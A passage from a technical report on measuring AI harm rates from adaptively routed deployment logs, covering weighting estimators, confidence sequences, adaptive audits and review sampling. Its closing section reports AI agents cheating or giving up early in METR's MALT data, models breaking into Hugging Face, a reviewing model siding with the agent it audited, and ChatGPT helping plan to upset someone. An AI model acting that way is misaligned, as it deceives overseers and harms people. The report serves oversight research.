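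Using the same floor for both types of query works better here than sending B a smaller share of the risky ones. A floor of 3% on ordinary queries and 1% on risky ones would cause 47 extra harms and give B's estimated rate a standard error of 0.068 points. A floor of 1.6% on both would cause about as many extra harms and lower the standard error to 0.060 points. For a given number of extra harms, the standard error is smallest when each type's floor is proportional to the square root of the ratio of B's harm rate to its excess over A's. That ratio is the same for both types here, so the best floors are equal.

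Whether the extra harms are acceptable depends mainly on what kind of harm they are. Fifty more coding errors that a test would catch are acceptable in exchange for knowing which model to use, but fifty more dangerous doses aren't. The case for a floor is strongest when both models have already met the company's standard for release and nobody knows which is safer, because the expected number of extra harms is then small. The harm from choosing the wrong model matters too. A company that believed the raw log and gave all its traffic to B would cause 2,900 extra harms per million queries, fifty times as many as a 2% floor would cause. If earlier tests have settled which model is safer, the floor only makes the estimate more precise, and that rarely justifies serious harm.

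To limit the floor's drawbacks, the company can run it for a limited period, or apply it only to ordinary queries and report a rate for those alone. It can also have B answer a random sample of risky queries without sending the answers to users. Reviewers can then grade the answers, with the same limits as when they grade blocked outputs.

### Adding a prediction

The augmented estimator starts from a prediction of each outcome and uses the log only to correct it. For query $t$, let $\hat m_t$ be the predicted chance of harm if A answers, calculated from earlier data and the query itself. The estimator averages the terms

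$$\hat\Gamma_t=\hat m_t+\frac{\mathbf{1}\{W_t=A\}}{e_t(A)}\bigl(Y_t-\hat m_t\bigr).$$

By the same argument, the second part has expected value $Y_t(A)-\hat m_t$, so the whole term still has expected value $Y_t(A)$. A poor prediction makes the estimate noisier but not biased. Statisticians call this estimator doubly robust because it also works when the propensities are wrong but the predictions are right on average for each kind of query.

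Good predictions can make the estimate much more accurate. In *Design-based theory for causal inference from adaptive experiments*, Li and Zhao (2026) simulated 2,000 units in which one recorded feature explained most of the outcome. The mean squared error was 0.023 with plain weighting and 0.002 with predictions from a linear model. But the predictions must come only from earlier data. When Li and Zhao trained a random forest, a flexible prediction method, on all the units, the 95% intervals contained the true value only 69% of the time. When they trained random forests only on earlier units, the intervals contained it at least 96% of the time.

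Using predictions reduces the standard error very little when harms are rare. Even perfect knowledge of B's harm rate on each type of query would cut the standard error of its weighted rate by less than 2%. The noise comes from which few answers turn out to be harmful, and knowing that a query has a 4% chance of harm barely helps predict which ones will be. The reduction is larger for capability scores. If a model succeeds on 80% of a million tasks and has a propensity of 2%, using its average success rate as the prediction cuts the standard error from 0.63 to 0.28 percentage points.

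Augmentation does prevent one mistake, which is weighting rewards instead of harms. Bandit logs often store a reward of 1 for a harmless answer and 0 for a harmful one. For model A, with a 0.1% harm rate and a 2% propensity, weighting the harms gives a standard error of 0.022 percentage points. Weighting the rewards and subtracting the result from 100% gives 0.70 points, seven times the harm rate itself. The error is larger because the number of queries A receives varies by chance, and each harmless answer now counts 50 times. If the augmentation uses a sensible prediction, it makes no difference whether the outcome is coded as harm or reward.

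Sengupta, Khamaru and colleagues (2026) proved in *Design Stability in Adaptive Experiments* that, under their conditions, augmentation with a running average never increases the large-sample variance. They add that the estimated variance may still be larger with augmentation, so the interval an analyst calculates can be wider.

### Why the errors may not be bell-shaped

An unbiased estimate can still have a misleading confidence interval, because the usual interval assumes that errors follow a normal distribution. In the monthly example, the average inverse propensity over the two months is about 1.6 for the model that wins the first month and 6 for the one that loses it. The standard errors of their weighted rates are therefore about 0.27 and 0.54 points. Since the two models are equally harmful, which standard error a model gets depends only on chance. More traffic shrinks both standard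 errors but doesn't make them equal, so the errors still don't follow a normal distribution.

Over many launches, the errors in the weighted harm rate follow a mixture of a narrow distribution and a wide one. The wide one applies after a bad first month and gives the weighted harm rate a long upper tail. Hadad and colleagues simulated this design a million times, with a million observations in each run, and the weighted estimates were still not normally distributed. When they divided each error by its own estimated standard error, the distribution was fairly close to normal.

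The problem is worse when a router almost stops using a model. Li and Zhao simulated 200 rounds of a rule that treated both options equally for the first 50, then picked the one with the worse record with a probability that shrank over time.

| How the minimum propensity shrinks with round $t$ | Value at round 200 | Coverage of 95% intervals | Average interval length |
|---|---|---|---|
| $t^{-0.3}$ | 20% | 94.9% | 96 |
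| $t^{-0.5}$ | 7% | 94.5% | 127 |
| $t^{-0.7}$ | 2.5% | 88.6% | 186 |
| $t^{-0.9}$ | 0.8% | 75.4% | 263 |

With the fastest decay, the intervals were almost three times as long as with the slowest, yet they missed the true value far more often. A long interval is therefore not necessarily conservative. If the router rarely tries a model, the log may not yet contain the few answers that would carry very large weights.

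### Adaptive weights

Hadad and colleagues restore the normal curve by giving each augmented term a second weight $v_t$, which depends only on the past:

$$\hat h_A=\frac{\sum_t v_t\,\hat\Gamma_t}{\sum_t v_t}.$$

The variance of $\hat\Gamma_t$ is roughly proportional to $1/e_t(A)$, so the variance of $v_t\hat\Gamma_t$ is proportional to $v_t^2/e_t(A)$. The simplest choice is to make $v_t$ proportional to $\sqrt{e_t(A)}$. Every query then contributes the same amount of variance, so the total no longer depends on which model happened to do well early on, as the normal approximation requires.

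Each answer's weight is now, in effect, one over the square root of its propensity. In the monthly example, each of the loser's second-month answers counts 2.2 times as much as a first-month answer, instead of five times. The standard error of the loser's rate falls from 0.52 points with augmentation alone to 0.41. The raw average has a standard error of 0.39 points, but it is biased.

A second scheme, designed for Thompson sampling, treats the total variance as a fixed amount to divide among the queries. If a model seems likely to keep its traffic, the scheme divides the remaining variance evenly over the remaining queries. If the model's propensity will probably shrink, the scheme assigns more of the variance to current queries, while the model still answers many of them. The scheme mixes the two plans according to the current propensity, which under Thompson sampling is also the probability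 that the model is the best one.

Both schemes bring back a small bias because the sum of the weights is random, but the bias disappears as the log grows. They also require the propensities to shrink more slowly than $1/t$. Routing rules with the lowest possible regret explore less than that, so a company would have to accept some extra harms to use them.

Hadad and colleagues tested the estimators on three options over as many as 100,000 rounds, using Thompson sampling with a minimum propensity that shrank as $t^{-0.7}$. They ran each setting 100,000 times. The ordinary interval around the raw average contained the true value far too rarely when the options were equal or nearly equal. Augmentation without the second weight was unbiased but had large errors and wide intervals for the worst option. The adaptively weighted intervals had roughly correct coverage, and the second scheme gave narrower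 intervals than the first. This held even when the worst option was far behind and was chosen in only about 50 of the 100,000 rounds.

That last result doesn't carry over to rare harms. The noise in those simulations was spread evenly over a fixed range, so 50 draws gave a fair picture of an option. A model with a 0.1% harm rate would most likely cause no harm in 50 answers, and reweighting can't recover its rate from a log that contains no harms.

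Despite its bias, the raw average often had the lowest mean squared error, especially when the options were far apart. So if all requests are alike, weighting can add more error through noise than it removes by reducing bias. This doesn't apply to routing by type of query, where the raw rates were wrong by factors of two to four.

### Clipping, held-out data and conditional likelihood

Other corrections are meant to avoid large weights, or weighting altogether. Several would give the wrong rate for B on average in the example with ordinary and risky queries, where B's true rate is 0.58%.

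| Method | Expected estimate of B's rate |
|---|---|
| Raw log | 0.25% |
| Held-out half of the log | 0.25% |
| Square-root weights calculated for each query | 0.34% |
| Inverse propensity weights clipped at 5 | 0.38% |
| Full inverse propensity weights | 0.58% |

Clipping replaces every weight above some limit with the limit. This reduces the noise, but it can only lower an estimated harm rate, which makes the model look safer than it is. The reduction comes from the queries that the router rarely sent to the model. Sengupta and colleagues consider designs that instead clip the router's probabilities, keeping every propensity between a chosen minimum and maximum. This amounts to setting a minimum level of random routing. It causes no bias, but it does cause the extra harm already described.

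The held-out method uses outcomes that the router never receives. Nie and colleagues draw two samples each time the rule picks an option, give the rule only the first, and average the second samples. A company could similarly withhold a random half of its harm labels from the router. This removes the bias from adaptive routing, since the withheld outcomes can't affect later choices. The method doesn't change which queries each model receives, so B's rate in the example stays at 0.25%.

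Nie and colleagues also propose a conditional likelihood method. Ordinary maximum likelihood estimates the true rates as those that make the recorded outcomes most probable. Their version uses the rates that make those outcomes most probable given the sequence of choices that the rule produced. If the rule dropped an option after one bad result, the method accounts for the fact that a better result would have kept the option in use. It requires the exact selection rule, a model of how outcomes vary, and random noise that the company adds to the rule before collecting any data.

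The experiments compared the methods over 8 to 40 rounds with two or five options. The figures give each method's mean squared error relative to that of the raw average.

| Method | Mean squared error relative to the raw average |
|---|---|
| Inverse propensity weighting (ε-greedy only) | 244% to 399% |
| Held-out data | 101% to 135% |
| Conditional likelihood | 40% to 99% |

The conditional likelihood method also removed at least 82% of the bias in every setting, but part of its advantage probably comes from the added noise rather than the likelihood. The noise was large compared with the differences between the options. If two options' recorded and true means both differed by 0.25, a greedy rule with this noise would pick the better one only 56% of the time. That is close to even random routing, which has little bias to correct. The raw averages in the comparison came from the rule without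 the noise. A company that couldn't accept a minimum share of random routing couldn't accept this much noise either. As Nie and colleagues say, neither of their methods can repair an existing log, because both change how the data are collected.

Batching suits a router that changes only once a month. *Adaptive Off-Policy Inference for M-Estimators Under Model Misspecification* (Leiner, Dunn and Ramdas, 2026) describes a 2020 proposal by Zhang and colleagues that fixes the selection rule within each batch and relies on large batches. Within one month the propensities don't change in response to that month's harms, so the month's estimate behaves like one from an ordinary experiment. An analyst can divide each month's error by its own standard error before combining the months. But every month needs enough harms. A model that receives 2% of 100,000 monthly queries and has a 0.1% harm rate would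 produce about two harms a month, which is too few for a normal approximation.

### When one rate doesn't fit all queries

The square-root weights in the table fail because they change the mix of queries. B's answers to ordinary queries have a propensity of 90% and its answers to risky ones 10%, so a weight of one over the square root corrects only part of the imbalance. This wouldn't bias the estimate if B had the same harm rate on every query. The method of Hadad and colleagues avoids the problem because it covers rules that don't use the query, and its second weight depends only on past data.

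Leiner and colleagues treat this as a case of a more general difficulty. An analyst usually fits a simplified model, such as a straight line for how the risk of harm grows with the length of a conversation. If the true relation is curved, the slope of the best line depends on which conversations are in the data, and a learning router keeps changing that mix. The analyst must therefore state a fixed reference rule, such as "each model answers half of every kind of query", and define the target as the slope that rule would produce. Only full inverse propensity weights preserve this target. To stabilise the variance, Leiner and colleagues add a second weight that depends on the past but not on the current query.

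The researchers tested the method on data from an osteoarthritis study, adding invented treatments, several of which tied for best. Intervals calculated without accounting for the adaptive choices fell short of the 90% coverage target under every learning rule. Plain inverse weighting and square-root weighting both needed far more data to reach 90%, and never reached it under Thompson sampling. The new intervals reached it throughout, but were noticeably wider when the researchers had to set aside part of the data to estimate the variance. The method also requires known propensities that stay above a fixed minimum.

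### Drifting traffic and routers that never settle

Deployment traffic changes over time as users find new tasks and attackers find new tricks. Plain and augmented weighting still work when this happens, because their proof handles each query separately and doesn't require queries to be alike. Adaptive weights can bias the estimate if the harm rate changes. Suppose a model's harm rate rises from 0.1% in the first half of the year to 0.3% in the second, while its propensity falls from 50% to 10%. Its average rate for the year is 0.2%, but square-root weights give the second half less than a third of the total weight and produce an estimate of 0.16%. Li and Zhao warn that adaptive reweighting can go wrong in this way. Adaptive weighting gives narrower intervals than the other two methods, but it requires assuming a constant harm rate.

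Whether the wider intervals are valid depends on how the router behaves in the long run. Sengupta and colleagues call a design strongly stable if its propensities approach a fixed value, and weakly stable if only the averages of the inverse propensities do. If a design is stable in either sense and its propensities stay away from 0 and 1, both plain and augmented weighting have normally distributed errors in large samples. The monthly router is not stable in either sense when its two models are equally harmful, because the average inverse propensity ends up at 1.6 in some launches and 6 in others. It would be stable if one model were clearly better, since it would then favor that model in nearly every launch.

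A single log isn't enough to tell whether another launch would have settled at the same propensities, even if the propensities in that log are steady. The outcome is least predictable in near-ties, which are common when harms are rare.

A company can avoid this problem by designing its router appropriately. Li and Zhao prove that normal intervals remain valid, even if the propensities never settle, when the router has a fixed floor and bases its choices only on recent outcomes. For the augmented estimator, the predictions must also either settle or rely on recent data. A router that uses only the last 10,000 of a million requests makes about a hundred nearly separate sets of choices, so lucky and unlucky stretches average out within a single log. If the router kept using all past outcomes, one unlucky week could affect its choices for the whole year.

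## Intervals that stay valid under adaptive choices and constant checking

Even if a router's design keeps a reweighted estimate's errors normally distributed, an ordinary 95% interval is valid only for a single calculation, at a sample size chosen without looking at the results. But engineers check a harm dashboard every morning, and they pause or widen a rollout on the first day the interval seems to settle the question.

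### What daily checking does to a 95% interval

On any given day, an ordinary 95% interval misses the true rate in 5% of repetitions. Some of the repetitions that miss on Tuesday didn't miss on Monday, so the share that have missed at least once keeps growing. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) gives figures for a trial that compares two equally good treatments and tests for a difference at the 5% level after each equal-sized batch of patients.

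| Number of looks | Chance of at least one false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |

The figures apply roughly to a dashboard that adds equal daily batches, if each batch contains enough harms for a normal approximation. By day 100, the interval has a 37% chance of having excluded the true rate at least once. That is lower than the 99% chance of at least one false alarm in a hundred independent tests, because each day's total includes all the earlier data and the errors are therefore correlated.

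Johari, Pekelis and Walsh (2015), in *Always Valid Inference*, point out that an experimenter who keeps checking until a result is significant is certain to get one eventually, even if there is no difference to find. They show a dashboard from a commercial testing service on which two identical versions appear to differ with more than 95% confidence.

Pocock's remedy is to use a stricter significance level at each look. With ten looks, testing at 1.06% each time brings the overall chance of a false alarm back to 5%. In a lymphoma trial that he analysed as if it had five planned looks, the difference at the last look was significant at the 5% level but not at the required 1.58%, so he didn't treat it as significant. This method works only if the organisers decide in advance how many times they will look. A company whose alerts recalculate the rate after every answer can't easily set that number.

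### A bet against the claim

Another approach doesn't need a schedule. In *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020) describe it as a game in which a gambler repeatedly bets against a proposed value. If the gambler makes a lot of money, the value is probably wrong.

Suppose a developer hopes to show that a model's harm rate is below 1%. The claim to bet against is that the rate is at least $m = 1\%$. The gambler starts with one unit of wealth, $W_0=1$, and after each answer the wealth becomes

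$$W_t = W_{t-1}\,\bigl(1+b_t(m-Y_t)\bigr),$$

where $Y_t$ is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one, and $b_t$ is the stake. A harmless answer multiplies the wealth by $1+b_tm$, and a harmful one multiplies it by $1-b_t(1-m)$. The stake must lie between 0 and $1/(1-m)$, so that the wealth never becomes negative.

If the claim is true, the gambler can't expect to gain. Take the average over the next outcome, holding fixed everything that has already happened:

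$$\mathbb{E}[W_t \mid \text{past}] = W_{t-1}\,\bigl(1+b_t(m-\mathbb{E}[Y_t\mid\text{past}])\bigr)\le W_{t-1}.$$

The inequality holds because under the claim the chance of harm on the next answer is at least $m$, so the term in brackets is at most 1. Wealth is then a supermartingale, meaning that its expected next value is at most its present value.

The stake can depend on anything already in the log, and so can the router's decision about when to use the model again. The gambler bets only on answers that this model gives. A router that drops the model after an unlucky start changes the number of bets but doesn't make any of them favourable. The proof therefore holds even when the model's traffic depends on its record, the dependence that biased the raw rate. It does require the chance of harm to be at least $m$ on every answer the model gives, so for now all requests have to be alike.

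Ville's inequality turns this into a test. If the claim is true, then for any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1,

$$P\left(W_t\ge \frac{1}{\alpha}\ \text{ at any time } t\right)\le\alpha.$$

With $\alpha = 5\%$, the threshold is 20. Suppose the gambler quits as soon as their wealth reaches 20, or at some distant cutoff if it hasn't by then. Every bet is fair or unfavourable, so the expected final wealth is at most 1. If the chance of reaching 20 by the cutoff were more than 5%, the expected final wealth would be more than $20\times5\% = 1$, a contradiction. This holds for every cutoff, so the chance of ever reaching 20 is also at most 5%. The developer can therefore check after every answer and reject the claim as soon as the wealth reaches 20.

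The wealth is a simple example of an e-process, a running measure of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 at any stopping time if the hypothesis is true.

### Choosing the stake

With a stake of 1, each harmless answer multiplies the wealth by 1.01, so the wealth passes 20 after 302 harmless answers in a row ($1.01^{302} \approx 20.2$). An ordinary test with a fixed sample size needs 299, because a model with a 1% harm rate has slightly less than a 5% chance of giving 299 harmless answers in a row. Constant checking requires only three more answers when every answer is harmless.

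But one harmful answer multiplies the wealth by 0.01, and the gambler needs about 463 more harmless answers to make up the loss. With a stake of 0.5, the first rejection takes 601 harmless answers, but a harmful answer roughly halves the wealth, and the gambler needs only about 137 more harmless answers to recover.

The developer can also split the initial wealth between the two stakes and add up the results. The total is still an e-process, because neither part is expected to grow if the claim is true.

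| Method | Harmless answers needed with no harm | With one harm | With two harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stake of 1 | 302 | 764 | 1,227 |
| Stake of 0.5 | 601 | 738 | 875 |
| Half the wealth on each | 355 | 755 | 1,003 |
| Fixed-size test that allows that many harms | 299 | 472 | 626 |

The fixed-size test needs the fewest answers in every column, but the developer has to choose the column before collecting any data. The divided bet is never the best of the three bets, but it avoids most of the extra answers that a badly chosen stake would require.

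Choosing a stake amounts to guessing the true harm rate. A poor guess can slow the test, but it doesn't affect error control. Wealth grows fastest in the long run when the stake is $(m-h)/(m(1-m))$, where $h$ is the true rate. For a true rate of 0.5%, this stake is about 0.5, and rejecting the 1% claim takes roughly 1,900 answers on average. A gambler who staked 1 on the same model would tend to lose money, even though the claim is false.

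Johari and colleagues spread the initial wealth over a range of possible effects. In their simulations, a spread that was wrong by a factor of ten made the average test less than 5% longer, and one wrong by a factor of 1,000 made it about twice as long. In January 2015, they launched the method on a commercial platform with thousands of clients.

### From a test to a confidence sequence

A developer usually wants a range for the harm rate as well as a verdict on one limit. To get one, the gambler can play a separate game against every possible $m$, using the same answers in each. The range contains every $m$ for which the gambler's wealth has never reached 20. It excludes the true rate only if wealth in the game against that rate reaches 20, and Ville's inequality limits the chance of that to 5%.

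The resulting series of ranges is a confidence sequence. In *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018) define this as a sequence of intervals that, with the stated probability, all contain the true value simultaneously. They prove that this is equivalent to requiring the interval to be valid whenever the analyst stops, for whatever reason.

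The next table gives upper limits from a stake of 0.5 in every game, beside the usual one-sided 95% limits for a fixed sample.

| Answers | Harms | Upper limit from the bets | Fixed-size upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0 | 1.20% | 0.60% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.74% | 0.47% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.20% | 0.17% |

The two columns get closer, but a constant stake eventually stops lowering the upper limit. If the true rate is 0.1%, the limit from a stake of 0.5 will never settle below about 0.14%, because bets that large lose money against values closer to the truth. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas therefore recommend stakes that shrink as answers accumulate and grow when the estimated variance is small. The interval's width then shrinks roughly as $\sqrt{\log t/t}$, compared with $1/\sqrt{t}$ for an ordinary interval. For a two-sided interval, the gambler splits the wealth equally between games against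 values that are too high and games against values that are too low.

Howard and colleagues found that one of their confidence sequences stayed less than twice as wide as the ordinary interval while the sample grew by a factor of 100,000. Shrinking an interval from twice the ordinary width back to that width still takes about four times as many answers. In return, the wider intervals keep false positives under control when the analyst checks repeatedly. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) simulated surveys in which people chose between two profiles and no attribute had any effect. The analyst checked after every ten respondents, from 100 to 2,500. Over 1,000 simulations, ordinary tests gave far too many false positives, while the tests designed for repeated checking kept the rate below 5%.

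Using the observed variance matters even more when harms are rare. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard formula for fixed samples, assumes the worst possible variance. With 100,000 answers and a harm rate of 0.1%, it gives a margin of 0.43 percentage points, about 22 times the ordinary margin of 0.02. An interval that allows constant checking but ignores the observed variance would be even wider.

### Betting on reweighted outcomes

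If a router sends model A mostly hard requests, a bet on A's raw outcomes concerns only the mix that A received. Inverse propensity weighting fixes this here too. Replace $Y_t$ with $X_t$, which is the outcome divided by the propensity if A answered and zero if it didn't. Given the past, $X_t$ averages A's harm rate on all traffic, so the same proof applies to

$$W_t=W_{t-1}\,\bigl(1+b_t(m-X_t)\bigr).$$

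The stake now has to be much smaller, because weighting can make a single harm count many times. If A gets 2% of requests at random, each of its harms counts 50 times, and the stake can't exceed about 0.02. With a stake of 0.01, a harm halves the wealth and every other request multiplies it by 1.0001. Rejecting the 1% claim takes about 30,000 requests if A causes no harm. A answers about 600 of them, which matches the 601 answers needed without weighting at a stake of 0.5.

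The gambler's wealth grows slightly when B answers because the request could have gone to A, where a harm would have halved it. The bet is fair only if the logged propensity is correct.

Karampatziakis, Mineiro and Ramdas (2021), in *Off-policy Confidence Sequences*, were the first to build such sequences for a selection rule other than the one that collected the data. Let $w$ be the weight on an outcome, $r$ the reward and $v$ the proposed average reward under the new rule. They multiply the wealth each time by

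$$1+\lambda_1(w-1)+\lambda_2(wr-v).$$

The first bet is on the weights, which average exactly 1. The second is the bet already described, in terms of rewards. Nobody can profit from the first bet in the long run, but it can cancel noise in the second. Suppose a log records a reward of 1 for each harmless answer, and model A gets 2% of requests. With the second bet alone, rejecting the 1% claim would typically take about 2.9 million requests, even if A caused no harm. The two bets together can reproduce the bet on weighted harms, which takes about 30,000 requests.

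The method assumes that one fixed rule collected the data, that requests are independent draws from the same source and that the analyst knows the largest possible weight. In a test on 1,000 simulated sequences of 100,000 outcomes each, coverage approached 95% from above, so the intervals were valid without being much wider than necessary. A version without the bet on the weights was more conservative. Karampatziakis and colleagues also compared interval widths over 500,000 outcomes. Their main method took 32 seconds, while a method that used a separate stake for each proposed value took almost three hours and gave slightly narrower intervals in most settings.

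One proposed use of the sequence is "gated deployment", in which a new rule replaces the old one only when the old rule's log shows that the new one is better. In a test on images of handwritten digits, the new rule's success rate was about 17 percentage points higher. The log was enough to establish that the new rule was better, at the 99% level, after 657 images. An ordinary randomised comparison needed only 440 images, but it used the untested rule on half of them. If the new rule had been worse, the success rate on those 220 images would have been lower than under the old rule.

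The gated method still needed random choices in the log, and the old rule gave each of the ten possible answers at least a 1% chance. For an AI service, the log can therefore be used to evaluate a new way of routing requests among existing models, but not a new model that has never answered a request, because overlap fails.

### Routers that learn and rates that drift

The assumption of a fixed rule excludes most of the routers in this report. *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* (Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues, 2022) removes it. The propensities can then depend on the whole history, as they do when a router learns from harms. The method still requires overlap, which rules out UCB1 but allows Thompson sampling if the company can calculate the sampling probabilities.

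They also remove the need to know the largest weight. In their example, most people get a new treatment with a probability of one in five, but a small high-risk group gets it with a probability of one in 1,000. Most weights are then 5, although the largest is 1,000. A method based on the largest weight gives a very wide interval, while the width of theirs depends mainly on the variance that actually occurs.

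Predictions of each outcome can narrow the interval further, as they do for augmented estimates. But the method must limit the predictions' influence to keep the wealth from going negative, and a looser limit requires smaller stakes. In simulations with easily predicted rewards, looser limits gave narrower intervals in long logs and wider ones in short logs.

The first main theorem of Waudby-Smith and colleagues assumes that the target rule's average outcome, given the past, stays constant. Their second allows this average to change in any way over time and gives an interval for its running average up to the present. In a simulation where the true value jumped after 1,000 rounds, the intervals from the first theorem stopped containing the running average, while those from the second continued to contain it.

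Even the second theorem requires that new requests and outcomes not depend on which models answered earlier requests, though they may depend on the requests themselves. If this condition fails, the interval still covers a well-defined average, but that average is no longer the rate that would have occurred if A had answered everything. Seasonal changes in traffic meet the condition. It fails when a coding agent inherits another model's code or when users leave after a harm.

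All these results also need recorded propensities. *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) explains that exact guarantees are typically impossible when an analyst has to estimate the propensities from a log. It offers confidence sequences that become valid only as the sample grows.

### An audit with two opposed hypotheses

Like the router, an auditor looking for a model's weak points chooses each case in light of earlier results, and often stops after 10 to 50 cases. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) note in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that such a search can't estimate the model's average performance, because the auditor picks hard cases on purpose. They instead test whether the model has a failure mode, which they define as a group of cases that makes up at least a set share of traffic (5% in their experiments)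 and on which the model's average score falls below a threshold.

The audit tests two hypotheses side by side. The first is that the model has no failure mode. The second is that, within a set budget of cases, the auditor's search will have settled on groups where the model fails. Rejecting the first means the audit has found a failure mode, and rejecting the second means the model has passed this particular audit.

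Each hypothesis has its own e-process. After each result, the simplest e-process for the model's hypothesis multiplies the wealth by the result's probability if the group is failing, divided by its probability at the threshold. This reverses the earlier bet, so errors now increase the wealth. With a threshold of 85% and a guess that the group's accuracy is 65%, a wrong answer multiplies the wealth by 2.33 and a right one by 0.76. If the guess is correct, the wealth reaches 20 after about 25 cases on average.

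Other versions learn the guess from the data or spread the wealth over possible starting times, since an auditor may need a while to find the weak group. In all of them, the auditor can choose groups freely but must draw each case at random from the chosen group. An auditor who picks the hardest case in a group could reject the model's hypothesis even though every large enough group is above the threshold.

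The auditor's test can't start until the budget runs out. Zhou and colleagues prove that before then, no valid test at the 5% level has more than a 5% chance of correctly passing a model, because the auditor might still find the failure. Once both tests are running, each can use the full 5% error rate instead of splitting it as two tests normally would, because at most one of the hypotheses can be true and so at most one rejection can be false.

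The first experiment used 448 science questions from GPQA with simulated results. In the failing versions, the model did badly in chemistry, with accuracies from 25–40% in the worst version to 60–77% in the mildest. Each audit could use up to 250 questions, and the researchers ran 100 audits per setting. Auditors that adapted during the audit found failures much more often than those that followed a fixed plan. An auditor that started with the weak group already identified could finish in 15 to 25 questions. When there was no failure mode, no method reported one.

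The fixed-plan auditors often passed models that had a failure mode. These passes weren't statistical errors, because the models did pass those weak audits, but a company could easily present them as proof of safety. Passing shows that a model has no failure mode only if the auditor's search is certain to find any that exists eventually and the budget is large enough.

The second experiment was an audit of a language-model system that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes, using 81 notes and 28 categories. The system's output matched human annotations 88% of the time overall and 58% to 100% of the time in individual categories. With the threshold at 83%, the learning auditor concentrated on the weak categories, although it wasn't given a list of them in advance.

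These audits are short because the failures are common. Suppose instead that the limit for a serious harm is 0.1% and the auditor already knows of a group where the rate is 1%. Even with the best stake, showing that the group exceeds the limit takes about 210 cases on average.

### What the guarantee depends on

The 5% error rate applies to claims about the labelled harm rate, even when the labels are wrong. If a judge finds only 60% of harms, a model with a true rate of 1.5% has a labelled rate of 0.9%, and with enough data the bet will reject the true claim that the model's rate is at least 1%. *CENTRY* (2026) describes a monitoring method that stays valid under constant checking and combines many synthetic labels with a few true ones, which someone still has to supply.

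Late labels cause a different error. If a service marks an answer harmless after a day but harm reports take a week, 302 harmless labels could arrive before the first harmful one. The developer should bet on answers in their original order and wait for each label. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) recommends methods of this kind for monitoring when true outcomes arrive late, but says nobody had yet used them to assess evidence for governance.

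A wrong propensity also invalidates the bet. If A's true propensity is 1% but the logged value is 2%, each harm gets half the weight it should. A model with a 1.2% harm rate then has an expected weighted rate of 0.6%, and a gambler who bets against a true claim with a sensible stake will tend to make money.

*When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026) shows that such monitors can fail badly when their assumptions don't hold. On real forecast streams, detectors with a formal guarantee on false alarms raised an alarm in all 135 runs, at every threshold tested. It recommends running the deployed monitor on clean data and publishing how often it alarms. A company could do this for a harm monitor by replaying a period that reviewers have fully labelled.

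After the model or traffic changes, an earlier rejection may not apply to the current harm rate. If version 1 gives 601 harmless answers, the bet with a stake of 0.5 rejects the claim that the rate is always at least 1%. If version 2 then causes harm in 2% of answers, the rejection is still correct, because the rate was below 1% for a while, but it provides no useful information about version 2. The average rate to date, and so an interval for it, can also differ from the current rate. After 10,000 answers at 0.5% and another 10,000 at 2%, the average is 1.25%, well below the current 2%.

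The developer can restart the wealth at 1 for each version, but each restart adds another chance of error. Ten separate tests of true claims at the 5% level have up to a 40% chance of at least one false rejection. Raising the threshold from 20 to 200 keeps that chance below 5%. At a stake of 0.5, each version then needs 1,063 harmless answers instead of 601. A company that reports only the safest-looking of ten models needs the same correction.

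A valid interval doesn't remove the bias in the recorded rate, but it shows how uncertain that rate is. In the earlier example of rollouts that halt at their first harm, the median rollout recorded 1.4%, but the upper limit from a stake of 0.5 would have been 10.8%. If the company publishes only the 1.4%, readers can't tell how little the rollout established. If the company later resumes the rollout with the same model and the same kind of traffic, it can continue from the existing wealth, and the limit will fall as harmless answers accumulate.

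## Choosing which interactions to review

The intervals in the previous section assume that every label is correct, but trustworthy labels are expensive. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the evaluation organisation METR investigated about 1,300 agent transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). METR spent roughly $400,000 on the analysis and left much of it to AI agents, according to *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026). METR warned that these agents were often unreliable, and that one of the models it used often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing.

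A company with millions of sessions can pay people to read very few of them, so it usually picks the suspicious ones. This finds more harm per hour of reading than picking at random, but it distorts any harm rate the company then calculates. The share of reviewed sessions that contain harm overestimates the rate across all traffic, because harm is more common in suspicious sessions. The number of harms found underestimates the total, because reviewers never open the sessions that nobody suspected.

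### Searching where users seem upset

OpenAI searches for unknown faults by looking at how users react. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, describes judges that look for ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood gets worse, then assess whether the model caused it. In one case, a user asked for a spreadsheet macro to delete certain data, and ChatGPT wrote one that deleted entire rows. The request was ambiguous, so the mistake became clear only when the user complained that all their data was gone.

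Conversations with worsening sentiment were about twice as likely to violate the Model Spec, OpenAI's rules for how its models should behave. If one conversation in ten shows worsening sentiment, and violations occur in 2% of those and 1% of the rest, the overall rate is 1.1%. A reviewer who read only the conversations with worsening sentiment would report 2% and find just 18% of the violations.

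The other 82% would probably be of a different kind. ChatGPT helped one user with a plan to make a girl they liked cry, and the search found the conversation because the user grew anxious about getting a reply. If the plan had gone well, the user's mood might not have revealed a problem. The search also covers only users whose settings let OpenAI use their data. These limits don't matter much if the aim is to discover new kinds of failure, which is the purpose Sheahan gives for the method.

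MALT, a dataset from METR (2025), gives an idea of how much a targeted search can miss. It contains 10,919 transcripts of AI agents working on software and research tasks. METR looked for agents that cheated or gave up early, using odd scores, keywords and automated classification to decide which transcripts to examine. It confirmed 171 cases, excluding runs in which it had told the agent to misbehave. It presumed that another 8,229 runs were benign without checking them by hand, and estimated that 6% of those labels, or about 490, were wrong. If each one is a missed case, the search found about a quarter of the total. METR cautions that the number of cases in MALT is a poor guide to how common such behaviour is.

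### When finds decide where to look next

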